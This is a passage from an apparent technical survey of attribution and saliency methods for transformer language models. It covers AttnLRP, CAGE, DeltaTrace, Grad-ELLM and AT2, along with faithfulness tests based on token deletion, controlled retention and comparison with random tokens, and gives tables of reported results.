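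Normalization needs its own rule for assigning relevance because making a vector longer hardly changes its normalized version. The gradient × input scores for normalization therefore add up to almost zero, and without that rule a bias term would absorb about 99 per cent of the relevance.

#### One backward pass

Arras and colleagues proved that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient × input with a few changes to the backward pass. For a product $z = ab$, an ordinary backward pass gives $a$ and $b$ a gradient × input score of $ab$ each, which counts the product twice. The program can instead compute

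$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

and treat the second half as a fixed number. The output is still $ab$, but both gradients are halved, so the two scores now add up to it. The softmax needs no change, because its rule already is gradient × input. This implementation took roughly half the time of an existing AttnLRP toolbox on BERT and was about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model.

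Newer work builds on this form. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models, and *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt contribute to the algorithms a language model writes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP directly on the graph of operations that software records for computing gradients, so it doesn't need a separate version for each type of model. Tan and colleagues point out that one backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden vector but not how much relevance flowed from one vector to another. To trace that flow, they start from many vectors and process them in batches.

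#### Results on an encoder-decoder model

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL with questions whose answers appear in a given text. The table shows how often the highest-scoring token was part of the answer, and how closely the tokens with positive scores matched the answer, where 1 is a perfect match. CP-LRP, an earlier version by Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weights as constants.

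| Method | Top token in the answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CP-LRP | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The modified gradients did far better than the ordinary ones. The results for integrated gradients are less informative because they were computed with only 20 steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for translation. Achtibat and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility, since the model may also use words outside the answer. The test also doesn't cover the prefix.

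### Whether a share is a fact about the model

All these methods can express the source and prefix contributions to a prediction as percentages, but they handle interactions differently. In $z = 2s + p + sp$ with $s = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the source alone contributes 2, the prefix alone contributes 0.5, and their interaction contributes 0.5. AttnLRP splits the interaction equally, which gives the source 2.25 out of 3, or 75 per cent. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give the same result.

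Under CP-LRP, the source's share rises to 83 per cent. In cross-attention, the value vectors come from the source, while the target prefix helps to set the attention weights. CP-LRP assigns the whole product of value and weight to the source, so the prefix gets no credit for directing attention to the right German word. Both methods conserve the total, so we can't use conservation to choose between them.

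You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that even a single rule can give two answers for the same function. A network that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 can start with either pair. The output is 24 in both cases, but splitting each product equally gives different relevance:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
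|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If the 2 came from the source and the other numbers from the prefix, the source share would be 25 per cent in the first network and 50 per cent in the second. Erasure gives each number a score of 24 in both networks.

You et al. found the same effect in small image classifiers whose attention has no softmax, so the order of multiplication can change without affecting the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. In a standard Transformer, the softmax prevents this reordering. An explanation can reasonably depend on how a network computes its output when networks use different evidence to reach the same answer, but changing the order of multiplication does not change the evidence.

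Treating attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, is a simplification, but it can bring the scores closer to erasure. On BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CP-LRP's scores correlated with erasure at 0.52 on one dataset, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On another, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. trace much of the difference to the softmax rule, especially in the middle and later layers.

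Arras and colleagues found that the best rule also depends on the model. They tested whether each method could find a verb's subject, using the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, so higher is better. ALTI-Logit is a relative of ALTI+ for decoder-only models that can explain a chosen word.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
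|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama but came third on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The best rule for one model may therefore not be the best for another.

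A statement such as "60 per cent of this prediction came from the source" therefore depends on both the model and the rule for dividing interactions. Comparisons are safer when both sides use the same rule. The fall in the source share after a disturbed prefix is the best-supported example, because it appears with both LRP and ALTI+. Even under a fixed rule, a comparison can mislead if inputs interact more in one model than in the other, because the rule then affects one result more. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as single operations, which would make the order of steps inside them irrelevant, but they leave developing such a method to future work.

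## Saliency in decoder-only language models

A decoder-only model reads the prompt and its own output as one sequence. The source and target prefix of a translation model become two parts of that sequence, distinguished only by position. If the prompt has 20 tokens, the saliency scores at positions 1 to 20 are for the prompt and later scores are for the generated text. One backward pass still gives the gradients for both parts.

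Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Each French word is an output when the model predicts it and an input to every later prediction. An analyst can therefore ask several different questions about the same answer:

| Question | Tokens that can get a score |
|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
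| Which prompt words mattered for "noir", given the French so far? | the prompt |
| Which prompt words mattered for the whole French sentence? | the prompt |

"Le chien est" may get most of the weight under the first question, and "black" under the second. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Suppose a model puts a false claim into a summary, and the heatmap for that claim gives most of the weight to the summary's preceding words. The heatmap shows only that those words helped predict the next one. The original document may still have played a part by leading the model to write them.

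Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, to short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total absolute attribution, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The other 36 per cent went to the chat template, the fixed markers around each message. Much of that fell on the marker that opens the sequence, which absorbs attention without carrying content, like the end-of-sentence marker in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation model.

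Holding the generated text fixed changes the prompt's integrated gradients but not its plain gradients, as with the source and prefix of a translation model. In Nguyen's test, the rankings of prompt tokens with and without the generated text held fixed had a correlation of 0.63, and only 56 per cent of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Integrated gradients has a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative blocks, or experts. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the input, the choice of experts can switch suddenly, and the output then jumps in a way that the gradients do not capture. Completeness requires a continuous output, so the scores may not add up to the total change in output. Nguyen tested OLMoE and found a median error of 121 per cent with 50 steps and 47 per cent with 200. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts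 to the one for the real input, the error fell to 37 and 17 per cent, but the scores then described a slightly different model, one that cannot change its experts.

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

To explain a whole answer at once, an analyst can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$F(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens. This is the log-probability of the complete answer. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, differentiate this sum, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses it for spans of several tokens.

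The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so gradient × input scores add up. If "black" scores 0.1 for "Le", 0 for "chien", −0.1 for "est" and 0.9 for "noir", it scores 0.9 for the sentence. Gradient norms don't add up this way, because opposite influences cancel in the summed gradient.

The sum also gives the tokens unequal influence. The factor $1 - p_t$ in the gradient of a log-probability is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1. All else being equal, the unlikely token affects the scores 90 times as much. This is useful when the unlikely tokens are the interesting ones, but a single unlikely token can dominate the explanation of a long answer.

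The summed score requires one backward pass, however long the answer is, while separate scores for each token of a 200-token answer require 200 passes. *HETA* also uses second derivatives, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens.

An analyst who wants separate scores for each sentence of the answer can sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and run one backward pass per sentence. A 200-token answer with ten sentences then takes ten passes instead of 200. With gradient × input, the scores for each sentence exactly equal the sum of the scores from separate passes for its tokens.

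### Influence through generated tokens

Suppose a prompt reads "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". When it predicts "10", it can take "12" from its own text and needs only the "2" from the prompt. The gradients for "10" may therefore be large at "12" and "2" but close to zero at "3" and "4".

Yet "3" and "4" clearly mattered, since with 5 boxes instead of 3, the model would probably have written "20" and then "18". The gradients don't capture this because they measure how the probability of "10" changes while "12" stays fixed. They include any effect the prompt has on the internal vectors at the position of "12", but not its effect on which token the model wrote there.

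An input token's indirect effect on later output, through the tokens the model generates in between, has no useful derivative. A tiny change to the embedding of an input token such as "3" almost never changes which token the model chooses, while a larger change can replace a generated token such as "12" with a different one. Methods for tracing indirect influence therefore usually score each generated token separately and then combine the scores.

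Suppose "10" draws 0.2 of its support directly from the prompt and 0.8 from "12", and "12" draws 0.9 of its support from the prompt. The prompt's combined share is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$$

The table shows where these shares might fall, with the last 0.1 for "12" assigned to the chat template:

| Prediction | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | Chat template | "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
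| "12" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| "10", direct influence | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "10", direct and indirect | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.08 | – |

Multiplying the shares gives the boxes most of the credit, where before they had none. This assumes that influence passes along in fixed proportions, as in a linear system, and that "10" depends on the same aspect of "12" that the prompt determined. The second assumption is reasonable here because the number itself matters at both steps. But if the prompt asked for a formal tone and the model wrote "therefore", the next word might depend on "therefore" only as a sign that a conclusion follows. Multiplying the shares would still give the request for a formal tone some of the credit for that conclusion.

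Another way to bring "3" and "4" back into the explanation is to compute saliency for the summed log-probability of the whole response, which includes the log-probability of "12". But the sum also includes every other generated token, whether or not the answer relied on it, so a long digression could affect the scores as much as the calculation did.

### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this multiplication into a general method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE). It works with any method that can score the earlier tokens for one prediction:

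1. For each generated token, score all the tokens before it, including earlier generated ones.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat each score as the weight of an arrow from the earlier token to the later one.
4. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt token to the output token, and add up the results for all paths.
5. If the output has several tokens, add up their scores.

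If the matrix $A$ holds the weights, with one row for each receiving token and zeros in the prompt's rows, step 4 has a closed form:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the paths through one generated token, $A^3$ the paths through two, and so on. The series is finite because tokens can only influence later tokens.

Every path eventually leads back to the prompt, so under the rule in step 2, the prompt's scores for each output token always add up to 1. In the pens example, the question and the chat template together receive 0.72 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 1. CAGE can therefore show which parts of the prompt mattered more than others, but it cannot show that the prompt as a whole mattered little, which might be useful to know when the model invents a fact.

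#### Tests against direct attribution

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The tasks were repeating some of the facts in a list, solving school mathematics problems, and answering questions from MorehopQA that require several pieces of information. They compared CAGE with direct attribution, which scores the prompt for each output token and adds up the results, ignoring any influence through earlier generated text.

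The experiments used five base methods. Integrated gradients ran for 20 steps from an end-of-sequence baseline, and another method multiplied these scores by attention weights. The other three changed whole sentences of the prompt. Perturbation replaced a sentence with end-of-sequence markers and measured the fall in log-probability. Context length probing measured the change in the full probability distribution, and ReAGent used a second language model to write replacements.

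To compare the scores, Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences one by one, from highest score to lowest, and tracked the probability of the original output. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for the larger Qwen model. A smaller area is better, because the probability should fall quickly if the method has found the sentences that mattered.

| Base method | MorehopQA, direct | MorehopQA, CAGE | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, CAGE |
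|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Perturbation | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across models, tasks, base methods and two versions of the test. The average improvement was between 11 and 16 per cent, depending on the task and model size. In the table, gradients gained much less from CAGE than perturbation. On MorehopQA, integrated gradients with CAGE were still well behind perturbation without it, so the choice of base method mattered more than adding CAGE.

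Walker and Ewetz also report an average gain of 40 per cent, but on a different measure. For the mathematics problems, they counted how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. Even scores do better on this measure, although one sentence may matter more than another. Integrated gradients again gained less consistently, and CAGE made them slightly worse on two of the four models.

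The results of this multiplication need careful interpretation, as one of Walker and Ewetz's examples shows. A model listed three facts from a prompt, and they used CAGE to attribute the second and third to parts of the prompt. CAGE also gave weight to the prompt sentence behind the first fact. They interpret this as the model tracking what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. But the model may have used its first item only as a guide to the list's format. CAGE would still pass credit back to the first fact, because it doesn't distinguish between the reasons one token can influence another.

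The rules in step 2 usually helped. Without them, scores could grow very large or change sign repeatedly as they passed through the graph. On MorehopQA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAGE with perturbation scored 0.186 with both rules and 0.214 with neither (lower is better), compared with 0.241 for direct attribution with the rules. With attention × integrated gradients, removing only the division by the total slightly improved the score, from 0.351 to 0.346. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it cannot show which parts of a prompt counted against an answer.

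### Longer outputs and conversations

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations with AI agents, where a detail from the first message may reach the final answer through several intermediate turns. The method traces each turn back to the turns that influenced it, instead of linking the final answer directly to its original source. With attention-based scores, this improved F1 for recovering the correct links by 23 to 44 percentage points.

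Tracing also helped a scorer that compares only the meaning of the turns, without using the model's internals. On one of the two datasets, the share of correct sources the scorer found rose from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent. Recovering the right source is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the model's computation, as a low alignment error rate was for translation.

FlashTrace (Pan et al., 2026) also traces attribution back through generated tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends tracing to models that read both images and text. It sums direct and indirect influence across the reasoning and adjusts for the different scales of image and text scores.

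#### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the response as a whole instead of tracing influence through it. The method computes the summed log-probability of a fixed response twice, once with the real prompt and once with the tokens to be scored replaced by end-of-sequence markers. It then divides the difference between the two results among those tokens as their scores.

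Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the real input. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, called a secant. For an operation with one input $a$ and output $h$, this is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where 1 marks the real run and 0 the masked one. For the saturated function from earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the secant from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so the score at $x = 2$ is 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 0. The scores for all tokens add up exactly to the measured difference, as with integrated gradients, but DeltaTrace needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

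When two changing values are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits their interaction equally, much as AttnLRP does. DeltaTrace's scores can therefore depend on the order of multiplication, the weakness You and colleagues found in LRP.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for three of the tasks, where lower is again better:

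| Method | HotpotQA | MATH | MoreHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| Perturbation | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.249 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.349 | 0.128 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest value on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the three that required the model to look up several keys in a long text. The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace, because the method divides up the effect of masking tokens and the test measures the effect of removing them. The test also scored the full reasoning and answer together, so the results don't show whether DeltaTrace can identify the prompt words behind the final answer alone.

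### Combining gradients with attention

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, developed Grad-ELLM, which takes gradients inside the attention blocks instead of at the embeddings. In each layer, it computes

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of token $i$'s value vector, $\lambda_i$ is the token's attention weight, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output. If a token has the value vector (2, 1), an attention weight of 0.6 and gradients of (0.5, −0.2), its score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. The method then combines the scores from several layers and repeats the process for each generated token.

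With ordinary attention weights, the sum inside the brackets would be gradient × input applied to the token's part of the attention output. Grad-ELLM replaces these weights with the raw query-key similarities, rescaled between 0 and 1, because the softmax often gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens. The scores therefore no longer describe the sum that the attention block computed. In higher layers, the vector at one position also contains information from other tokens, so a high score for a position does not necessarily mean that the token at that position mattered.

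Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Their protocol removes or keeps the same expected amount of input for every method. When they removed high-scoring tokens and measured how far the output changed, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, with 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for the next best methods. When they kept the high-scoring tokens instead, several simpler methods did better, including gradient × input.

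Grad-ELLM's lead depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the first model, it scored 2.398 on BoolQ and no more than 0.8 on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, its average on that model would be 0.55, behind plain attention at 0.57. On the other model, its average would be 0.526, almost the same as random scores at 0.523. These results are too close to establish that adding attention improves on ordinary gradients.

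### Learning attention weights from ablations

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduced AT2, which doesn't use gradients to score tokens. It starts from the observation that some attention heads follow relevant information while others attend to seemingly unrelated tokens, so averaging over heads can mislead. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, but the average attention across heads was highest on an apparently arbitrary token.

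AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. The score for source $i$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_h(i)$$

where $a_h(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ to the source, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $\theta_h$ is the coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and masked a random half of the tokens, on average, 32 times for each. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the response would change.

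This training takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, but each model needs it only once. AT2 can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. The main alternative in the paper fits a new linear model to each answer from at least 32 ablations, so AT2 uses less computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

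AT2 consistently did better than gradients and average attention in tests on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It was about as accurate as a new linear model fitted to each answer using many ablations. Training AT2 on general instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

The gradient baseline was the summed L1 norm from a single backward pass, so the comparison doesn't cover SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or AttnLRP. AT2 also learns to predict the effects of ablations, which are what the tests measure.

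Ding and colleagues' objection to attention also applies to AT2, which gives the same scores for a one-token answer whether the analyst asks about "21" or "25".

### Reasoning text and retrieved documents

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find which parts of the reasoning the answer relied on, an analyst can score the generated text, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* calls thought attribution. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen, AT2 again did better than the gradient norm. These scores show which thoughts influenced the answer but not which parts of the prompt led to those thoughts, so a full explanation also needs a method such as CAGE.

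Admoni and colleagues studied explanations that a model writes after its answer. They computed attributions for the answer and for each of five explanations, then measured whether the answer and each explanation relied on the same words of the question. Their collection covers more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models.

The agreement depended strongly on the attribution method. For the larger model on a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation was 0.42 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking words. Agreement was about the same for correct and wrong answers.

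Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations whose attributions matched the answer's. This made the two sets of attributions more consistent, including on other datasets, but only when measured with the attribution method used in training.

#### Retrieved documents

When a system retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt, high-scoring passages can serve as citations. MIRAGE (Qi et al., 2024) uses a model's internals to link answers to retrieved documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that a source can influence a statement without supporting it. A high attribution score is therefore not enough to verify a citation. A document may also support a claim that the model would have made without it.

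The scores can also help shorten the prompt. HotpotQA questions require information from two passages among several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers on 4,000 of these questions. It helped more than selecting passages by average attention or by a linear model fitted with 32 ablations. This improvement is indirect evidence of faithfulness, because any method that finds the relevant passages would help, whether or not the model had used them the first time.

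### From tokens to internal features

Gradients can also link an output to features inside the model. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) get these features from transcoders, small networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from the output token's logit, so a feature that raises all logits equally scores zero. They then multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of this difference with respect to that activation, which is gradient × input with a feature in place of an embedding, and average the scores over the tokens of a generated answer. They sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and found that answers with similar meanings could rely on different features.

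## Testing whether saliency scores are faithful

Nobody knows in advance how much each token affected a trained model's output, so researchers have to test saliency scores indirectly. They delete high-scoring tokens and measure the effect, build cases where they know which tokens the model must have used, or check that the scores change when they change the model. These tests address faithfulness more directly than comparing the scores with word alignments does.

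### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

If a model relied on certain tokens, deleting them should change its prediction more than deleting others. DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark ERASER (2020) made two measures of this standard. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the prediction and $r$ the set of highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

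Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tokens in $r$ are missing, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the tokens in $r$ remain, so lower is better.

Suppose a translation model gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.80 in the debate sentence, and three methods each select two tokens. The numbers are invented:

| Selected tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
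|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladies, Kollegen | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| liebe, Kollegen | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Herr, Zunächst | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

"Liebe" and "Kollegen" are nearly enough to predict "gentlemen", but removing them has little effect because the prefix still contains "ladies and". This selection therefore scores almost as badly on comprehensiveness as "Herr" and "Zunächst". The two measures can give conflicting results when the input contains redundant evidence.

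A more general objection is that deleting tokens produces text unlike anything in the training data. For example, "Ladies" alone is not a full source sentence, and "Kollegen" alone is not a normal partial translation. The model's output may change because the input is malformed, even if the deleted tokens contributed little.

### Controlling how much text remains

Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a softer test that also uses their size. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. A token with a score of 0.9 survives in about 90 per cent of the random trials. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary have moved:

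$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Here $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance from the original probabilities when high-scoring tokens are likely to be kept, $D_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when they are likely to be removed, and $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher values are better for both measures.

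Huang and Chan found that this test rewards methods for giving high scores in general. Higher scores keep more of the text, and more text usually brings the output closer to the original, whichever tokens it contains. Their protocol therefore raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

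where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the second 1.1. Squaring the first method's scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, which also add up to 1.1. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

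The correction changes the ranking of methods considerably. The table gives soft sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB film reviews. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and Value Zeroing sets one token's internal vectors to zero at a time.

| Method | Average words kept | Original test | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
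| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The last two columns have different scales, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful. Random scores came second in the original test, ahead of every established method, and last in the controlled test. Attention rose from seventh in the original test to first in the controlled one.

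The gradient methods scored almost the same on the controlled test when results were averaged over five datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, soft sufficiency was 0.500 for plain gradients and 0.504 for both gradient × input and integrated gradients, compared with 0.427 for random scores. On Llama-3.1-70B, attention scored highest.

The results for soft comprehensiveness are less encouraging. On Mistral-7B, random scores reached 0.499, slightly more than plain gradients (0.490) and gradient × input (0.493). On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores also beat gradient × input and integrated gradients. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had put the most important tokens in the wrong order.

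The result also depends on whether the model can adjust its attention when tokens are missing. Normally, it recomputes its attention weights and can rely more on the tokens that remain. Huang and Chan also ran the test with these weights frozen at their original values. On the smaller Llama model, Grad-ELLM ranked first on comprehensiveness in the ordinary test but seventh of nine with frozen attention. Huang and Chan had also chosen how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each model and dataset, based on its results on these same measures, which gives it an advantage over methods without such tuning.

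The protocol puts gradient methods at a disadvantage in two ways. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot show that a token counted against the prediction, and integrated gradients ran with only 16 steps. The protocol makes comparisons between methods fairer, but its inputs are still unnatural because, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, zeroed embeddings are unlike ordinary text.

### Comparing with random tokens

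Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison with chance into the test itself. They keep the highest-scoring 20 per cent of tokens and compute how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction and $\emptyset$ is the prompt with no text to classify. They then do the same for 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

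In one illustration, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this retention beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty also repeat the test by replacing the other words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. They first filter out replacement words that indicate a label. The input keeps its length but becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 per cent, although the explanation has not changed.

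They call explanations faithful if the win rate is above 60 per cent and worse than random if it is below 50. The 60 per cent threshold is low for a single sentence. They calculate the p-value by adding 1 to the number of random sets that did at least as well and dividing by 51, so even a win rate of 92 per cent gives a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. The evidence comes from averaging over many examples, 500 per dataset in their main tests.

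#### How the verdict depends on the removal method

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives some of the win rates as percentages. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and dataset | Scores from | Deletion | Replacement |
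|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDB | attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | attention | 60.6 | 52.4 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention does slightly better than gradients under deletion, but far worse than gradients, and worse than random, under replacement. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across 55 per cent, the threshold at which Basu and Chakraborty begin to count evidence as positive. On long reviews, deletion usually gave the lower win rate. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long text damages it badly, whereas replacement preserves its length.

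A third way of removing text, replacing the other tokens with a marker for unknown words, gave a different result again. On a sample of 100 SST-2 sentences, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 12.9 per cent with this method and 59.8 per cent with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty treat such markers as unsuitable for left-to-right language models.

Gradients did poorly with deletion. Their win rate was below 50 per cent in 14 of the 28 combinations, compared with four for attention, although some of these values were only just below. On SST-2, gradients did worse than attention on all seven models and worse than random on five. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive" and several similar phrases, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" above the adjectives, and the explanation beat none of the random sets. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradients did much better, with a win rate of 91.4 per cent for Qwen.

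The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Across five prompts for SST-2, attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent. On e-SNLI, gradients' win rate varied even more, from 14.7 to 68.6 per cent. But GPT-2 answered only 31 to 34 per cent of the e-SNLI questions correctly, which is about chance with three possible answers, so explanations of those answers are a poor basis for judging a method.

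#### Why a raw score can mislead

Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test with ordinary comprehensiveness, using steps of written reasoning instead of tokens. They counted a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as positive. The two tests disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was positive. In one case, comprehensiveness was 0.95 and the win rate was 19 per cent. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, so a large drop did not show that the chosen steps mattered more than others.

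On e-SNLI, win rates were almost unrelated to how well the highlighted tokens matched the ones people had marked, with correlations below 0.04 for three models. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test faithfulness without human labels.

### Tests with a known answer

#### Agreement and coreference

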